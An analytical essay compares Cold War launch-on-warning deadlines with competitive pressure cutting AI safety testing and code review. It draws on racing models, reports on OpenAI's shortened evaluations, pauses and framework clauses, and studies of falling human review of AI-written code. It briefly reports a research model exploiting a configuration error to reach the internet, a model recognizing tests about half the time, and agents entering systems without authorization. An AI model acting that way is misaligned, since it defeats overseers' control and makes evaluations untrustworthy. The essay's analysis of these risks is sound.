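AI could help officers recognize a false warning sooner. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the U.S. Space Force. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a heat signal with signals from past launches or check for signs that a sensor has failed.

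Whether this makes a mistaken launch less likely depends on what governments do with the time saved. Suppose officers now take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and AI cuts this to 1.5. By the same simple formula used for the Cold War alarms, the share of alarms still unresolved at an 8-minute deadline falls from about 10 percent to 0.5 percent. If leaders respond to the better software by shortening the deadline to 4 minutes, the share rises to about 7 percent, which erases most of the benefit. At 3 minutes it is about 14 percent, higher than before they had the software.

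A government might shorten the deadline because it wants to launch its missiles sooner, or because it has come to trust the software. That trust would be hard to justify, because engineers have data from many missile tests but none from a large nuclear attack. An officer who has seen the software be right for years may also stop questioning it.

AI could also make leaders more afraid to wait. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, on the "especially destabilizing" prospect of using AI to track other states' nuclear forces continuously. If leaders believe that AI can find their mobile missiles and submarines, they have a new reason to launch on warning, even if the belief is wrong.

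### Threats made by machine

A government might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Delegating Destruction* with a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

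In the first study, 800 British adults each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and they also thought a nuclear accident was more likely. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed British military action, compared with 11 percent of the others.

The second study, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant. In the third study, 117 members of Parliament read both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support military action against the automated threat, but they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent for both.

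The results therefore conflict on how automation affects people's decisions. The legislators may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down. In their magazine article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the two researchers say that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, which simplifies their findings. They also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, something a real government might never know.

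According to Podvig, Soviet planners in the 1980s discussed switching on automatic retaliation in a crisis and telling the enemy it was on, but the leadership did not support the idea and the system never operated that way.

Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. These pledges rule out a machine that launches by itself, but a leader would still be keeping them if he approved a launch after spending two minutes on an AI assessment that combines data from several sources.

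## Does competition shorten human review of AI systems in a similar way?

Competition has probably shortened some human review of AI systems, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that fear of a first strike led to faster launch. Human review means people checking an AI system or its output before anyone releases it, lets it act or relies on it. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reportedly cut its testers' time with a new model from months to days while trying to keep up with rivals. But in 2026 it twice paused training and held back a new model.

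A rival's speed determines how long a president has to decide on a nuclear launch and how long testers have to review an AI system. A president with too little time may act on a false alarm. Rushed testers may make the opposite mistake and miss a real danger.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

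Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The three researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

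*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

With µ = 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race would end in disaster half the time. Both would do better if they both took every precaution, because each would then have a 50 percent chance of building a working AI. But if one of them cut its safety level to about 0.82, it would finish first two times in three, and its chance of building a working AI would rise to 54 percent. The other's best reply would be about 0.70, the first team's reply to that would be about 0.62, and so on down to 0.5, where each would have only a 25 percent chance of success.

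With five such teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the two original rivals minded losing only half as much, both would choose complete safety. Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two bitter rivals, the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is the gap in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The gap is often small, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

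This result is bleaker than Schelling's for two nuclear powers. In his game, governments have no reason to attack unless they greatly fear each other, but in this example a team cuts corners even when it is certain that its rival is being careful.

Much depends on the model's assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, identifies two: precautions always slow a team down, and a disaster hurts every team equally. Under the second assumption, a team loses no more from a disaster it causes than from one a rival causes. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the danger instead falls on the developer that ignores safety, which gives each developer a selfish reason to be careful. The length of the race also matters in that model. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, because a lawsuit or a ruined reputation would hurt the company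 that caused the harm, but a large enough disaster would hurt everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competing companies race however large the possible catastrophe is. In the standard theory of investment, a costly mistake is a reason to wait, but waiting is less valuable to a company that fears coming second. Holding back also gives a company little protection from a rival's mistake if the catastrophe would strike every competitor.

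These models are theoretical, like Schelling's, and don't show how large the effect is in any real company. Armstrong and his co-authors also treat the race as a single choice with one winner, whereas companies release many AI systems, learn from each one, and can make agreements or be regulated.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of its report. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but only days with the new o3 model. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

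The sources were mostly anonymous, and some of them objected to the company's actions. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* takes its headline from a current tester, who said this was a time to be more cautious, not less. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supported part of the story under its own name. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR saying it evaluated the new models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools.

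OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is possible, because a team with good software might learn more in a week than an earlier team learned in a month.

The software would have to be very good, however. Suppose, for illustration, that testers need 30 days on average to discover a particular dangerous ability, and that the time follows the same exponential pattern as the Cold War false alarms. They would miss it about 0.2 percent of the time after 180 days and about 79 percent of the time after 7 days. Testers who worked ten times as fast would still miss it about 10 percent of the time in a week. They would have to work about 26 times as fast to do as well as the six-month team.

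Some tests are also hard to speed up. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had promised special misuse tests, which required custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts, but had performed them only on older, less capable models. Another complaint was that testers sometimes received a "checkpoint", a version saved before training ended. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

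OpenAI's own explanation suggests that the pace of releases influenced the pace of testing. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an announcement from the same month, the company wrote that it could now improve its models more frequently and had built automated evaluations to "keep up with this faster cadence". It also promised to continue slower, expert-led investigations. This does not prove that competition caused the faster releases, but the sources said it did, and the company had no technical need to release models faster.

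### Rules that depend on rivals

The announcement introduced a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under one clause, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

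The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but it might not protect the whole industry. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, four companies with the same clause are at 8, and a careless developer releases a system at 2. All four could drop to 3 and still be more protective than that developer. Each drop might also make the condition about overall risk easier for the next company to meet, since that company would seem to add less to the existing danger.

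*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), an episode from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, paraphrases OpenAI's clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which omits the conditions. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours still described this as something OpenAI might do, not something it had done. The clause may not last, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the whole framework.

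Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved in a similar direction in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause in a new policy.

These rules resemble the launch-under-attack option of 1979. A company has prepared to relax its precautions if a rival forces it to, but hopes not to. In both cases, having the option doesn't show how anyone would use it. But Armstrong and his co-authors would expect it to matter, because a company that knows its rivals may relax their precautions if it does has less reason to think that its own caution will make the race safe.

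### Who reads the code?

Researchers have better data on how people check what AI systems produce than on testing before release. Much of that data concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before the developer adds them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told his engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 percent of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI, and the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

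| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share accepted into the program | 91% | 85% |

The company had also hired more developers, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. Based on the percentages in the table, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to 99. The number that drew a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were working harder than before but still not keeping up.

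Lighter review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. He and colleagues call the acceptance rate "essentially flat", although the share that developers did not accept rose from 9 to 15 percent. These signs are reassuring but limited, because developers only undo mistakes they have noticed. The researchers warn that their measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

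The study is also indirect evidence about competition, because the pressure came from an internal target and the company sells software to other businesses rather than building frontier models. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and wanted its staff to experiment, so the effects might be smaller elsewhere.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. For pull requests without traces of AI, the share formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80 percent. For those with traces of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each person contributed.

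The largest difference was among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their review rate fell below 30 percent in the full set of projects. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of their work in early 2024, before they had agents, so the fall should be measured from 50 percent rather than 80. Public projects may also differ from the private code that companies use to train their best models.

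*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a website where many programmers share code, received no review. Other AI agents usually dominated the reviews that did take place, and people often took part by giving the agent further instructions instead of judging the code themselves.

Not all studies agree. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. similarly found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. These results are consistent with the others if people review a smaller share of AI-written code but spend longer on the code they do review.

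Together, the code studies show that review gets worse when people produce work faster than others can read it. This would happen whether the speed came from pressure from a rival or an ambitious manager, or from the convenience of the tools.

Supervising agents while they act is harder still, and in 2026 AI agents reached real computer systems without authorization. Blaming competition for this would require evidence that a slower company would have prevented it. But the response is relevant to the assumption that safety measures slow a company down. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, which a rival without such monitoring could use for training or for customers.

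### Companies that slowed down

Competition alone does not determine how long companies spend on safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests of Astra, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September the company placed the model at "Critical", the top level of risk in its framework, which required stronger safeguards.

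OpenAI paused again that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training in 2026 too.

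OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, acknowledges that new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The company had reason to present itself as careful, but delays cost money and give rivals an opportunity, so they are better evidence of care than a promise.

The pauses were short, though, and the second one followed a failure. 80,000 Hours adds that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. One reason for their doubt was that the model recognized when it was being tested about half the time. Extra days of testing would not have solved that problem, because a model that behaves well only under test conditions would also pass a longer test.

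The race was still under way when OpenAI published its November statement. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, dated 19 November, describes new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had all arrived at about the same time. OpenAI's models included GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the version it had withheld. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* still listed GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model on 3 December.

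In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the development of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately slowing the whole industry. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Their testimony is useful because they see the pressure directly and many of them would lose money from a slowdown. But it is also convenient for them, because a company that blames its rivals can avoid explaining its own choices.

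Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and in a second part on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation, which include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, and a speed limit meant to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely. Anthropic also took some voluntary steps. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be first.

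The competitive pressure seems to be real, but the people under it have some freedom to resist. The evidence would be stronger if companies published how many days testers had with each model, what the testers found each day, and when the company learned of a rival's plans. If competition shortens testing, testers should get less time when a rival is about to release something and more when no rival is close to a release.

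### Opposite mistakes

In both cases, one side's speed limits how long the other can spend checking. But a president could not delay an incoming Soviet missile, and waiting ten more minutes might have meant losing the United States' own missiles. A company chooses its release date, often days or weeks ahead, and can postpone it. Ten more days of review usually means losing some customers, but a rival's new model doesn't destroy the one still in the laboratory. The company's choice is therefore less stark than the "use or lose" choice that worried the Pentagon's reviewers in 1978.

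The two kinds of time pressure also differ in what happens by default if time runs out while the evidence is still unclear. Nuclear missiles stay in their silos unless a leader orders a launch, which is the safer outcome, but a new AI model is normally released on schedule unless someone finds a reason to stop it. If testers have found no problems by then, the model may be safe, or they may not have had enough time to find them.

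This difference affects how much evidence a decision-maker should demand. A leader who acts on a false nuclear alarm may start a war, while a company that acts on a false alarm about its own model loses some weeks. Nuclear officers therefore have good reason to insist on strong evidence before they act, but AI companies can reasonably pause on weak evidence. If a company adopted a rule like dual phenomenology and delayed a release only when two independent tests both found a danger, it would let more dangers through.

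Companies can require reviewers to find positive evidence that a model is safe before it can be used, so that a lack of time delays the model instead of leaving its dangers undetected. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Requiring evidence of safety will only work if managers don't lower the standard when the planned release date arrives.

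A company can also correct some mistakes afterward. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, much as Strategic Air Command could call back a bomber. But once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't call back the copies, just as the command couldn't call back a missile in flight. It also can't undo what an agent has already done to someone else's computer. Even when a model is easy to withdraw, someone has to notice the problem first, and hurried testing can miss it.

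For these reasons, a shorter deadline for AI review is usually less dangerous than a shorter deadline for nuclear launch, but people may have to act under one much more often. No leader is known to have faced a nuclear warning that the responsible officers believed, whereas AI companies decide whether to release a model many times a year. A small increase in the chance of missing a danger can therefore matter. If each release had a 1 percent chance of carrying a serious flaw that testers missed, the chance that at least one of 50 releases carried such a flaw would be about 39 percent. If the chance per release were 3 percent, it would be about 78 percent.

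### What would let a company wait?

Submarines let a president wait because the United States could still retaliate after losing its silos. An AI company can similarly wait if it expects to stay in business and keep its influence over the technology after a rival releases something first.

A lead over competitors could provide this confidence. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, when everyone's capabilities are known, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But only one company can be ahead at a time, whereas both superpowers could have submarines. A lead also disappears when rivals catch up. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one index of capabilities and trailed it by only three points on another, so neither company had much of a lead.

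The gap between countries is wider. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the Americans, for example by training on the output of American models or copying methods already shown to work.

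This means waiting would reduce the American lead less than it seems. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects such delays to leave the true gap roughly unchanged. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

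Those are estimates about an untried policy, and Chinese developers might find other ways to improve. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, also thinks a few months would be far too little. He believes making advanced AI safe will require many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. If he is right, a lead can allow longer testing of individual models but cannot replace an agreement with China.

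A company could also wait if it had less to lose by coming second. A windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to share any enormous profits, is meant to reduce that loss. In the racing model the clause would lower *e*, but in the example of the two bitter rivals *e* had to fall by half before both took every precaution.

OpenAI interrupted its training twice and withheld a model, yet still had one near the top a few weeks later. This suggests that a company may already be able to bear coming second for a while, although 80,000 Hours argues that a company loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week it holds back. OpenAI's is a single case, and a pause of several months might have ended differently, but it is evidence against the belief that any delay is ruinous. The equivalent mistake in the Cold War was to treat losing the ICBMs as losing the whole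 deterrent.

The closest match to a submarine force would probably be a rule that bound every serious competitor, with each able to check that the others were following it. All the companies could then be confident at the same time that they would not lose their places by waiting. OpenAI took a small step toward this in late November 2026. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it published figures on how well its models had learned to predict text over the years, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace the industry. Such figures would help only if outsiders could confirm them.

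### Restarting after a pause

A joint pause by several companies might end in something like a re-alerting race. Each would worry that another was about to resume, and the first to restart would gain a lead. Companies that expected this might keep their chips, data and plans ready throughout the pause. They would then all restart in a hurry at nearly the same time, and people would be most anxious to catch up when they most needed to check their work.

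The danger should be smaller than in the nuclear case. The first country to re-alert its missiles could destroy the other's within an hour, but a company that resumed training before its rivals would need weeks or months to produce a better model, giving them time to respond. The rivals would also still have everything they had when the pause began. The two cases would be more alike if AI systems could improve themselves so quickly that a short head start became permanent, as many of the people who call for slower development fear.

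Secrecy would make a restart more dangerous. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026 but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This broke no agreement, because the company had paused on its own. But if its rivals had paused too, they would have been waiting for three weeks after it restarted. Once they found out, they would have had good reason to distrust the next pause.

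Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The plan depends on knowing how fast China is moving. American officials might overestimate Chinese progress, as their predecessors may have misread the purpose of the Soviet missile build-up. They would then have companies move too quickly, and Chinese officials who saw this would have a reason to hurry as well.

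The remedies are similar to those for re-alerting. Companies could agree in advance on the order in which they would restart, give notice before doing so, and increase their computing power in steps that inspectors could observe. They could also keep the same tests after the pause, so that the first to resume training would not automatically be the first to release a model. It would be best to settle this before a pause began, when nobody knew who would be behind at the end.
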